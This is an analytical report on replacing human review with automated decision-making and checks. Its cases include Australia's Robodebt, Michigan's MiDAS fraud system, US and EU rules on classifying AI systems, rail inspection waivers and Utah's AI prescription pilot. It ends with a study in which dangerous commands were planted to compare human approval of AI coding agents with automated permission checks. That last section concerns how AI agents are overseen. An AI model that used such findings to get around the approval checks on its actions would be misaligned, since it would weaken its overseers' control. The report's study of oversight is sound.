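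Recipients could challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove one. Human Services corrected those debts, did not refer the rulings for appeal, and continued averaging for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore. When a recipient went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that this was not enough to establish a debt.

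One outside review did conclude, in April 2017, that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. It was by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, and ministers cited it against critics for years. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. The Commission did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

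Both inquiries accepted that two officials who developed the scheme sincerely thought it was legal. Compliance officers had long used averaging as a last resort, after a thorough search for better evidence, and the two officials saw no difference in principle between that and using it when a recipient simply failed to reply. Their belief was convenient and nobody had checked it, which fits the research on self-serving judgement. The commission also found that few of Golightly's subordinates dared to bring her bad news.

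### The consultants' missing report

In February 2017 Human Services hired the consultancy PwC for A$853,859 to review how it ran the scheme. The contract called for a final report, but the work did not cover whether averaging produced accurate debts. Officials soon wanted help recovering more money. In March a PwC partner, Shane West, wrote to a colleague that the department expected to fall well short of its savings targets and seemed "desperate to stem the bleeding".

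Malisa Golightly did much to shape the slides PwC prepared for the minister. Late one evening she asked the consultants to add, if it was their view, that the online approach was still right, and they agreed within 13 minutes. West later asked a colleague how much they were "selling the message of Malisa" and how much they were presenting their own analysis.

By the end of May, PwC had a 106-page draft report that supported the scheme's aims but called for a redesign and a revised savings forecast. A minister in a later government told Parliament that the draft also put the error rate at 27% or more (Department of Social Services, *Questions without notice on the Royal Commission into Robodebt*). PwC never delivered the report, but the department paid the full fee. Holmes told West at a hearing that his account of this "challenges credulity" (InDaily, *Nod and a wink to bury negative robodebt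 report*, 2023). PwC later promised to repay the money, according to Crikey (2023).

The two inquiries disagree about who stopped the report. Holmes concluded that Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, stopped it, fearing for the department's reputation and her own. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found it more likely that Golightly, who had died before either inquiry could question her, made the decision without Campbell. It based this finding partly on Golightly's closer control of the project and partly on Campbell's sworn denial.

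Holmes and the commission also disagree about how much the department concealed. Holmes considered the draft far more critical than the slides the minister saw. The commission thought the slides were just as damning but likely to stay secret because they were Cabinet papers, whereas somebody might leak the report or obtain it under freedom-of-information law. On the commission's account, the minister knew about the failures, and the department hid them only from the public. The scheme then ran for another two and a half years.

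The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.75 billion in debts. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* also lists A$971 million in costs to government agencies and A$112 million in compensation, and iTnews reports that the government offered A$475 million more in September 2025. The last three sums total about A$1.56 billion, more than the A$1.1 billion that the first round of reviews was supposed to save. That total does not include the distress of people who received false debts, some of whom had trouble feeding their families.

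The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the departments finalise any draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. This rule would not have covered PwC's draft, because that was not legal advice. The commission also proposed a body with the power to audit automated decisions, and genuine consultation with front-line staff on new programmes.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

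Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a $47 million system called MiDAS in October 2013. The software looked for signs of fraud in benefit claims, decided whether the claimant was guilty and imposed a penalty, often without a person checking the decision. According to press accounts, the agency laid off about 400 people, roughly a third of its staff, around the same time. The agency ended automatic findings in August 2015 and has since left such decisions to trained staff.

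The agency checked the accuracy of these findings only after Congressman Sander Levin asked for a review and claimants sued. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the results for cases that the computer decided alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers cases in which staff had some part, and WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports the final totals.

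| Fraud findings | Reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement (by May 2017) | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Final totals (August 2017) | more than 62,000 | about 44,000 | about 70% |

The agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, and staff may have handled different kinds of claims, so the table can't be used to conclude that staff prevented half of the errors. Almost half of the findings in the second group were wrong even though staff were involved. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's quarterly wages, much as Robodebt averaged annual income. A reviewer who sees only the average has little chance of noticing the mistake. A reversal means only that the agency withdrew the accusation of fraud, so some of these claimants may still have received too much money.

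Even mediocre review would probably have been worth its cost. The agency refunded $20.8 million, or about $335 for each of the 62,000 cases. At $100 per case, review would have covered its cost by preventing 30% of the money from being wrongly collected. But the agency would have had to pay for the review, while claimants bore the loss until they were refunded.

The final review covered people who had not appealed, according to WKAR. An agency that judged its accuracy by the number of successful appeals would have missed all 44,000 of these errors.

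### How US agencies classify their systems

The testing duties in the White House memo M-25-21 apply only to "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memo presumes that certain uses qualify, including federal employment decisions and biometric identification, but officials can decide that a particular system does not.

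An agency must test a high-impact AI system, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train the staff involved, let affected people appeal and give the public a way to comment. The agency's chief AI officer may waive any of these safeguards. An agency that uses a waiver at least acknowledges that the system is high-impact, whereas one that classifies the system as something else does not have to apply the safeguards at all.

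Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that the Department of Homeland Security uses this route for its immigration enforcement tools. The department's AI inventory lists several tools that are presumed high-impact under the memo. The department says these tools are not high-impact because its staff do not rely fully on the output when making decisions. Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that people cannot judge a case independently once they have seen the machine's answer.

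One example is a surveillance tower that detects people near the border. Homeland Security says its software "merely alerts" agents to something it has learned to detect. Froude answers that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

The evidence on automation bias supports Froude's general point, though it shows that people defer to machines often, not always. The tower is also one of the easier cases for human review, because an agent at the scene can see whether the software has mistaken a cow for a person. It is harder to check a system whose output is a judgement about someone, such as a summary of a job application.

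The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for federal agencies, addressed the use of AI in hiring in August 2026. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM considers four uses generally not high-impact: writing job announcements, evaluating applicants, checking files before an offer and analysing hiring data. OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result has supplied a separate justification for the decision. It adds that human oversight alone does not exempt a system from being classed as high-impact.

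OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said that the memo was meant to help "overly cautious" agencies that treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. That is a fair complaint about software that drafts job advertisements. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, welcomed the clearer instructions but worried about tools that evaluate applicants. Their summaries and recommendations can strongly affect who gets a job, and under OPM's reading an agency need not test the tools before using them.

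The time saved by such a tool may depend on officials not doing the review that OPM describes. Suppose an official has 300 applications and needs ten minutes to read each one, or 50 hours in total. Reading AI summaries instead, at a minute each, takes five hours, but the official saves the other 45 by not reading the applications. If the official also reads the 30 applications that the software rates highest, the total rises to ten hours, but the 270 rejected applicants have had no independent review.

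An agency that wants to keep a system out of the high-impact category therefore has a reason to overstate how well people check it, while a sponsor that wants to remove the reviewers has a reason to understate how well they do so. The same agency can describe its reviewers as independent and thorough when it classifies the system, then point out a few years later that they almost never disagree with the software and propose removing them. By classifying the system as low-impact, the agency would have avoided the test that could have shown its first claim to be false. If it then ended review, it would lose its reason for treating the system as low-impact and would have to classify it again.

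### Self-classification in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives a similar choice to the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The Act lists sensitive uses that normally count as high-risk, including many in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk despite being on the list, if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

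- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The last two conditions reward a provider for describing the human role generously. A company that sells software to rank benefit claims might call the ranking "preparatory" because a caseworker makes the decision. But the provider doesn't employ the caseworkers and may not know whether they have two minutes or twenty to review each claim.

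Article 6(3) is stricter than the American rule on profiling, the automatic evaluation of personal characteristics such as reliability or performance at work. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, however carefully someone reviews its output. Many of the applicant-evaluation tools that OPM considers generally not high-impact would probably fall under this rule. A provider that decides its listed system is not high-risk must document its reasoning before selling the system and show that documentation to regulators on request. Regulators can overrule the provider and fine it for misclassifying a system to escape the rules.

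The 2026 amendment to the Act kept the four conditions and the rule on profiling. The European Commission had proposed to abolish the requirement that providers enter exempted systems in a public EU database, but the Council and Parliament kept that safeguard too. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and that the first of these duties would now take effect in December 2027. Until then, there will be little evidence of how providers use the exemption.

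### Meta's product reviews

Private companies can decide for themselves what needs human review. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, employees used to review most planned product changes for risks such as privacy violations and harm to young users. In May 2025 the broadcaster NPR, citing internal documents, reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

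Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still review "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents suggested it was also considering automation in more sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. According to press reports, its chief privacy and compliance officer, Michel Protti, told staff that replacing bespoke manual reviews with a more consistent, automated process had made compliance more accurate and reliable.

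That may be true, since software can apply a fixed rule more consistently than a hurried reviewer. To check it, someone would have to give both processes the same product changes and count the problems each found. An audit of the automated decisions alone would not show what the former reviewers would have caught. It could also miss risks a team left out of the questionnaire, unless the auditors examined the product itself. The teams that fill in the questionnaires want to launch their products, and their answers help determine whether a person reviews those products.

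## Government pilots run by the companies that benefit

Meta could automate its product reviews without asking anyone, but railroads and medical companies in the US generally need a regulator's permission before they drop a human check, and the regulator may grant it only for a trial period. The company runs the trial, because it owns the track or the software, and reports the results to an agency that has few other sources of data. In two current cases, track inspection and prescription renewals, the agencies have published the terms, so outsiders can work out what each trial can prove.

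### What track machines measure

Federal rules require inspectors to visually inspect busier US main-line track twice a week. In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads (AAR), a trade group, asked to cut this to twice a month and add a monthly run by a track geometry measurement system. That December, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), which regulates rail safety, granted part of the request by allowing one visual inspection a week.

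A geometry system consists of sensors on a rail vehicle. It measures the distance between the rails (gauge), whether each rail runs straight and even (alignment and profile), the difference in height between the two rails (crosslevel) and how sharply that difference changes (warp). It also calculates the highest speed allowed in each curve. It can detect deviations of a fraction of an inch, which an inspector in a passing truck would probably miss.

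Inspectors also look for faults that haven't changed the track's shape, such as cracked joints, missing bolts, rotten ties, blocked drains and worn switches. Geometry sensors don't measure any of these. Cameras and ground-penetrating radar can find some of them, but the regulator lets railroads decide whether to use these tools.

Whether a geometry reading counts as a defect depends on how fast trains may go. The rails can be at most 57.5 inches apart where freight trains may run at 60 mph, and at most 57.75 inches apart where the limit is 40 mph. A gap of 57.6 inches is therefore a defect on the faster track but legal on the slower one. The agency counts a defect when trains would have to slow down by at least one speed class for the track to comply, and a "multiclass" defect when they would have to slow down by two or more.

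The number of defects the machines find isn't comparable to the number the inspectors find, because the two counts measure different things. Suppose that in a year the machine records 40 defects on a stretch of line and the inspectors record four. If the 40 are slight errors in gauge and the four are cracked joints, the machine can't replace the inspectors. Its total also depends on how often it runs, since a second run over unrepaired track records the same defects again. The inspectors' total depends on how much time they have and what they think is worth writing down. If they visit half as often, they may record fewer defects, which would look like an improvement in the track.

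A decision about inspectors should depend more on how long the faults that only they can find stay in the track. If visits are evenly spaced and an inspector always spots a cracked joint, a crack goes unnoticed for an average of 1.75 days with two inspections a week, 3.5 days with one a week, and about 7.6 days with two a month. A monthly geometry run does not shorten these times.

### Trials that kept the inspectors

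In 2018 the agency approved five trials that the largest freight railroads had proposed. Each combined geometry runs with a slightly different frequency of visual inspection. But several of the railroads never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum, so their data can show the effect of adding machines but not of removing inspectors.

The trials did produce evidence in favour of the machines. The railroads reported that geometry defects fell, presumably because they repaired what the machines found, and the agency concluded that the trials had demonstrated "potential safety benefits" from automated measurement. A working group of the agency's advisory committee met 11 times to review the results but decided that it could not reach a consensus, and the committee's task closed in March 2024 without a recommendation. The agency had let BNSF Railway extend its trial to more routes in 2021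 but refused a similar request from Norfolk Southern in 2022.

Three commuter railroads in the north-eastern US also received permission to inspect weekly, the first in the 1970s, provided they added a track geometry run every quarter. The agency treats these cases separately because commuter lines have very different equipment and operations.

The AAR's request drew 34 public comments. Railroads and their supporters argued that the machines find defects earlier, that inspectors could spend more time on high-risk places, and that fewer visits would mean fewer injuries to inspectors. Labour unions, several senators, and groups representing railroad passengers and state rail safety managers objected. They doubted that the machines could find enough defects and thought the railroads wanted too long to deal with the defects the machines did find. Working inspectors described what they look for,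 particularly at switches.

Both sides have money at stake, since railroads pay for inspections and union members are paid to do them. The unions' point about switches still has some force, because the monthly geometry run need not cover crossovers or the diverging routes at switches. A separate federal rule still requires inspectors to check switches on foot every month. The agency replied that it "needs data to confirm" the railroads' arguments. The earlier trials could have provided some of that data if more railroads had reduced inspections.

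### What the rail regulator granted

The agency kept the railroads' basic plan but tightened most of the terms.

| | Railroads' request | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Inspector travels over each main track itself | Once a month | Every two weeks, as before |
| Geometry run | Monthly | At least monthly |
| Response to an ordinary geometry defect | Within 72 hours | Within 24 hours |
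| Response to a multiclass defect | Within 48 hours | At once |
| Return to twice-weekly inspection | After two months above a limit | From the next inspection week |

The limits are 2.0 geometry defects and 0.1 multiclass defects per 100 miles tested. A railroad that exceeds either limit must go back to inspecting twice a week until it meets both. Each month it must report its defects, inspections, missed inspections and derailments to the agency, which is to publish these reports with its own analysis. The waiver lasts five years and is open to all railroads, including commuter lines. After the first year, the agency will consider whether to allow even fewer visual inspections.

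The waiver also forbids a railroad from hiding defects by imposing a temporary speed limit just before a geometry run and lifting it afterwards without making repairs. At the lower speed, a 57.6-inch gap would no longer count as a defect. Railroads must be able to produce repair records on request. A railroad may still slow trains for safety, as long as it keeps the lower limit until it makes the repair.

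But the automatic return to twice-weekly inspection depends only on geometry. If weekly inspection lets cracked joints go unnoticed for longer, the geometry counts won't rise and the second weekly inspection won't come back. The agency could still find out from the monthly reports, which also list visual defects, or from its own inspectors, and it can pause the waiver if their findings differ significantly from the railroad's. A rise in derailments would be the clearest warning, but track-caused derailments are rare enough that a year without one on a given line would prove little.

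Railroads also choose which lines take part and propose how to group them when calculating defect rates. Suppose one line has eight defects in 100 miles and the others have nine in 900. Grouped together, they average 1.7 per 100 miles and pass, although the first line is at four times the limit. A large group is also risky for the railroad, because all of its lines lose the waiver if the group fails. But the multiclass limit favors large groups, because it allows only one such defect per 1,000 miles tested, and a group with only 300 miles fails if it has even one. The agency says railroads should consider similarities in traffic and operations when they form groups, and lets them change the groups only once a year.

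A railroad employee reviews the machine's readings and can dismiss a reading as wrong, for instance when the gauge appears to spike at a switch. The 24-hour deadline starts only when that employee validates the reading. The agency requires the review to be prompt but doesn't specify how many hours it may take.

The railroads may also choose whether to measure the benefits the AAR promised, which are earlier detection, fewer injuries to inspectors and better efficiency. Those that volunteer propose their own measures. If the agency rejects a measure, the railroad keeps the waiver, but nobody may use the data to support the claimed benefit. The agency has already specified that a fall in injuries to train crews would not show that track inspectors are safer. But a railroad that expects a poor result can decline to measure it, so the published benefits will probably come from the railroads with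 the best results.

Every railroad must report how much it actually reduced visual inspections, which addresses the main flaw of the earlier trials. If a railroad did not reduce them, its results can't count as evidence that a reduction is safe.

### The terms of Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's pilot with Doctronic also withdraws human review in steps. Published accounts of these steps differ, but most of the differences can be resolved from the signed contract, which the state released as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). Under the contract, physicians check every renewal in the first two phases, in advance for 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. In a third phase, they review only 5–10% of renewals each month.

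Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company checks only 10% of cases, but under the contract, sampling doesn't start until the third phase.

The state has since changed one rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now leaves the first phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. This is a substantial improvement because, under the old rule, most of the first 250 prescriptions could have been for blood pressure pills, and blood thinners could have lost advance review after a few checks. With nine groups, for example, physicians would check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. Even so, 250 prescriptions per group are too few to rule out rare but serious errors.

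The contract lists the rate of agreement between physicians and the AI as a benchmark for moving on, but sets no minimum. The state can therefore decide what rate is good enough after it has seen the result.

### From 99.2% to 91% and 97%

Before the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, a page for patients, cites the same figure. But deciding what to do about a new sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug.

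Matching treatment plans is also an easy test to pass. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 405 of the 500 visits (81%), while the plans matched in 496. So in at least 91 visits, the AI and the clinician put different diagnoses first but had matching plans. That may be harmless, since many minor illnesses call for the same rest and fluids, but a matching plan is weak evidence that the AI understood the case.

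In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of the pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises them. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician.

| What the figure compares | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Treatment plans, 500 urgent-care visits before launch | 99.2% |
| First diagnoses, same visits | 81% |
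| Renewals the AI recommended: first physician agreed | 91% |
| Renewals the AI recommended: first or second physician agreed | 97% |
| Cases the AI passed on: physician agreed that this was necessary | 69% |

The 91% and the 97% describe the same renewals. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first physician approved 91 and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other nine. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician then reviewed these cases and disagreed with most of the requests for more information. The second physician approved about six more, leaving about three that neither approved.

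A second opinion could therefore only change a "no" to a "yes". Suppose second physicians had reviewed all 100 renewals and had also asked for more information in nine: the three cases that both physicians questioned, and six of the 91 that the first physician had approved. Both physicians would then have approved 85. With the same doctors and the same patients, agreement would be 97% if one approval is enough and 85% if two are required.

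The second reviews are still useful. Physicians often disagree about whether a patient needs another blood test, and a request for one doesn't mean the renewal was wrong. Some of the first physicians may have been too cautious. But if the state wants to know how often physicians in general would object, 91% is the better figure, because it comes from a single review of every case.

Whether a pilot advances could depend on which figure is used. For newer pilots in which AI diagnoses and treats simple conditions such as acne, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires at least 95% agreement before physicians stop reviewing prescriptions in advance. Doctronic doesn't have to meet that standard, but it would pass with 97% and fail with 91%. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the results "very reasonable" and gave only the higher figure,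 though it correctly explained that this meant agreement by at least one of two physicians.

Utah officials also told the medical board, in slides titled *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. The published figures can't establish this because they include second opinions only on renewals that the first physician had questioned. The two physicians agreed on only about a third of those. To find out how often physicians normally agree, the state would need two opinions on a random sample of all cases.

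These percentages may also be based on very few cases. If 250 patients made one request each, the AI would recommend about 180 renewals. First physicians would question 16 of these, and both physicians would question about five. Judging a few cases differently would then change the result by a percentage point or two.

### Who reviewed the renewals

The reviewing physicians worked with Doctronic, which has a lot to gain if they agree with its AI. Doctronic's founders, quoted in Marginal Revolution, expect the cost of an AI consultation to fall from a few dollars to pennies. If a physician still has to read each case, the physician's time will soon be nearly the whole cost of a renewal.

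The physicians did question one in eleven of the renewals the AI recommended, but their other main finding also suits the company. They judged 31% of the cases that the AI had passed on to be overly cautious, and one of the founders, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If the AI recommended renewal in all of these cases, it would recommend about 81% of renewals instead of 72%. The 91% agreement rate would not cover the additional renewals, which would come from the cases the AI had been least willing to approve.

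The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Patients photograph their pill bottle and answer questions, and the system looks up recent prescriptions in a national database. If a patient forgets to mention a kidney problem, the AI and the physician may both approve the renewal, and the pilot will count this as agreement. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that its chair, Alan Smith, raised this concern in May. The same month, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make access to patients' health records a condition of the pilot. The state's slides to the board list improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

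Harm that appears later is also hard to detect. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The contract requires the company to report bad outcomes it learns of, but a patient who has a bleed two months after a renewal will go to a hospital, which may have no reason to contact Doctronic. When the AI and the physicians disagreed, the company assessed the risk as minor to moderate at most.

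One clause in the contract affects the physicians' incentives. The state's licensing division agrees not to enforce certain rules on professional conduct against Doctronic's clinicians merely because they are the named prescriber on a renewal that relies on the AI, provided they have no direct contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the state's website, where the state tells the public that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". Patients can still sue for malpractice. The protection seems to cover being the named prescriber more than reviewing carelessly, so it will matter most once physicians stop checking renewals in advance.

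### The medical board's objection

In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because the dose may need to change or a new drug may interact with the old one. It also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety.

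The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day, refusing to suspend the pilot because a physician was still approving every renewal. It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state had no financial interest in any company. It also objected that the board members had written their letter outside a public meeting. In May the board unanimously ratified the letter at a public meeting and asked for a joint session with the AI office. The board and the office have since set up a working group.

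The board's members are mostly physicians and physician assistants, whose professions now control refills, so they have an interest in whether human oversight is required. Their letter contains no data on how well the current arrangement works. Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI's questions about side effects and other drugs may be more thorough than what many patients get now. The pilot can't settle this because it has no comparison group of ordinary renewals. It also can't yet show how many patients avoid running out of medicine, which is the main benefit Doctronic promises. The state says it has no robust evidence on benefits so far.

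The state has interests too, even without money at stake. Its AI office has a legal mandate to foster innovation as well as protect the public. The office negotiated the contract, monitors the company, publishes the results and must agree before review is relaxed. It told the board that it had about 40 further proposals to evaluate, and if its first medical pilot failed, the rest of the programme would suffer. But the office has published the contract and the unflattering figures as well as the good ones, and it can cancel the pilot at any time. Its advisory group includes Michelle Mello of Stanford, who has criticised the contract for not making clear how far Doctronic is accountable for injuries, and has warned that the company could later expand what the system does with less scrutiny.

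The office has also started an independent review. The office's slides mention both a third-party evaluation and third-party validation of the reported data. Validation could confirm that physicians approved 91% of the recommended renewals, but someone would have to examine the patients' records to find out whether those approvals were right. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, makes a similar point in a letter to the board. It argues that agreement rates alone don't establish safety, and that evaluators should also check whether the system misses clinically important problems. It wants physicians to keep approving renewals until independent evidence shows that the system is safe without them. The college also has a professional interest, but its argument about agreement rates is correct regardless.

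### One pilot in the cockpit

A European regulator commissioned its own study before it would consider letting airlines reduce a human check. Aircraft manufacturers wanted to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, an arrangement known as extended minimum-crew operations. Two pilots would still handle take-off and landing. Long flights that now need three or four pilots might need only two, which would save airlines a lot of money. Pilots' unions campaigned against the idea.

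The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gave the study to a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, a research institute. The researchers built a framework for assessing the risks and did not count errors on real flights. They identified what could go wrong with only one pilot at the controls and asked whether existing cockpits and procedures could keep the flight as safe as with two. A lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep with nobody there to notice, and nobody would cross-check the pilot's actions. Toilet breaks would also be a problem, and in an emergency a colleague who had just woken up might have to take over.

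EASA concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpit designs, the evidence was not enough to show that flying with one pilot in the cruise would be as safe as flying with two. The researchers did not prove that it was more dangerous, but they required proof of equal safety before any airline could try it. American regulators allow a limited change first and collect much of the evidence afterwards.

The three cases differ in too many ways to show that company-run pilots favour removing human checks and independent studies favour keeping them. A failure in the cockpit can kill hundreds of people at once, whereas a physician can often correct a bad prescription renewal at the next appointment. The European study examined a future arrangement on paper, while the American pilots use systems already operating on real tracks and patients. The regulators also demanded different levels of proof. Any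 of these differences could explain the results even if who ran each study had no influence, and a manufacturer might have reached the same conclusion as the European study about today's cockpits.

The American results don't fit well either with the idea that companies running their own pilots get the results they want. The railroads ran their own trials but got only part of what they wanted, and physicians working with Doctronic questioned 9% of its recommended renewals. To isolate the effect of who runs a study, researchers would need many assessments of similar systems, some by companies and some by outsiders. Even with hundreds of medical trials to compare, Flacco and colleagues could not separate the funder's influence from the other explanations.

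## AI developers' studies of replacing human approval with automated checks

Unlike Doctronic and the railroads, a company that makes an AI coding agent can reduce human review by changing a default setting. Anthropic did so in August 2026 for its coding agent, Claude Code, which had until then asked most users to approve its commands one at a time. To support the change, it published a large experiment that compared people with an automated check. The experiment's main numbers are clear, but Anthropic sells the product and chose which kind of human review to test.

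### Why developers want fewer prompts

A coding agent writes software by editing files and running commands on a user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent's default settings required users to approve every file change and shell command, so they could not leave a large task running unattended. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and asks for approval before it does anything outside. In both products, an automated check can now decide these requests instead of the user. Anthropic calls this feature auto mode, and OpenAI calls it Auto-review.

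Both companies benefit when agents run longer without a person, partly because customers who pay by use spend more when their agents do more. Anthropic says the change makes its newer models more practical to leave running for hours, and reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (code changes submitted for review). These customers chose auto mode themselves, so some may have been busier developers anyway. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, OpenAI's account of its own check, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) complain that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for permission.

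The companies argue that frequent permission prompts are unsafe as well as annoying because they cause approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which covers almost any program the agent might write.

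Outside research supports the AI developers on this point. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of them, the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully read the code an agent writes, the figure was still 61%. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice were less careful about an agent's actions than those who didn't.

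A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If only 3% of prompts deserve a refusal, a perfect reviewer will approve the other 97%. OpenAI's automated check approves about 99% of requests, and the company doesn't take this as a sign of inattention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, adds that people may keep approving because of fatigue or delivery pressure, so their approvals don't show that they want the system to decide for them. Researchers have to plant errors to tell whether a high approval rate reflects careless reviewers or a well-behaved agent.

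### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

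The testers stopped 143 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%, and auto mode stopped 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers stopped six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
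| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and the tester for every command would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone, and raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Six is a small number, but allowing for chance, the gain is probably between 0.2 and 1.2 percentage points.

The testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed than of those it blocked. They stopped 14.6% of the blocked commands, but only 6 of the 116 missed ones (5.2%). If their failures had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Some commands were presumably hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

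Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and reading each prompt takes ten seconds of a developer's time, worth 25 cents. In a million prompts, the automated check would miss about 110 of the 1,000 dangerous commands. Reviewers who performed like these testers would stop about six of those 110 and use $250,000 of developer time, or roughly $44,000 per command stopped. If reviewers could stop 60% of the 110, the cost would fall to about $3,800 each. Whether human approval is worth keeping alongside the check therefore depends on whether people can review much better than these testers did.

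Anthropic's August article also gives no figure for how many harmless commands auto mode or the testers blocked in these sessions, so the comparison leaves out this kind of error.

### What kind of review the study measured

Anthropic studied whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through approval prompts. This comparison is sensible for choosing a default setting, which mostly affects people who never change it. But because the study tested only the prompts that the company was about to replace, it is a poor basis for deciding whether people can usefully review an agent's actions at all.

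The testers could have looked worse than real users because they worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to protect. They could also have looked better, because they knew someone was evaluating them and because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes are often subtle.

The human catch rate also depended on when the dangerous command appeared. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed about the same. An evaluator could have raised or lowered the human result by planting the commands earlier or later. But even 17% is far below auto mode's 89%, so the timing can't explain why auto mode did better.

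A different form of review might have narrowed the gap more. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of prompts for single actions. Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, but the difference suggests that they read plans. The difference may also reflect how much information users are shown. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, the format with the least information. A preview of file changes or a plan in plain language gives the reviewer more information to judge.

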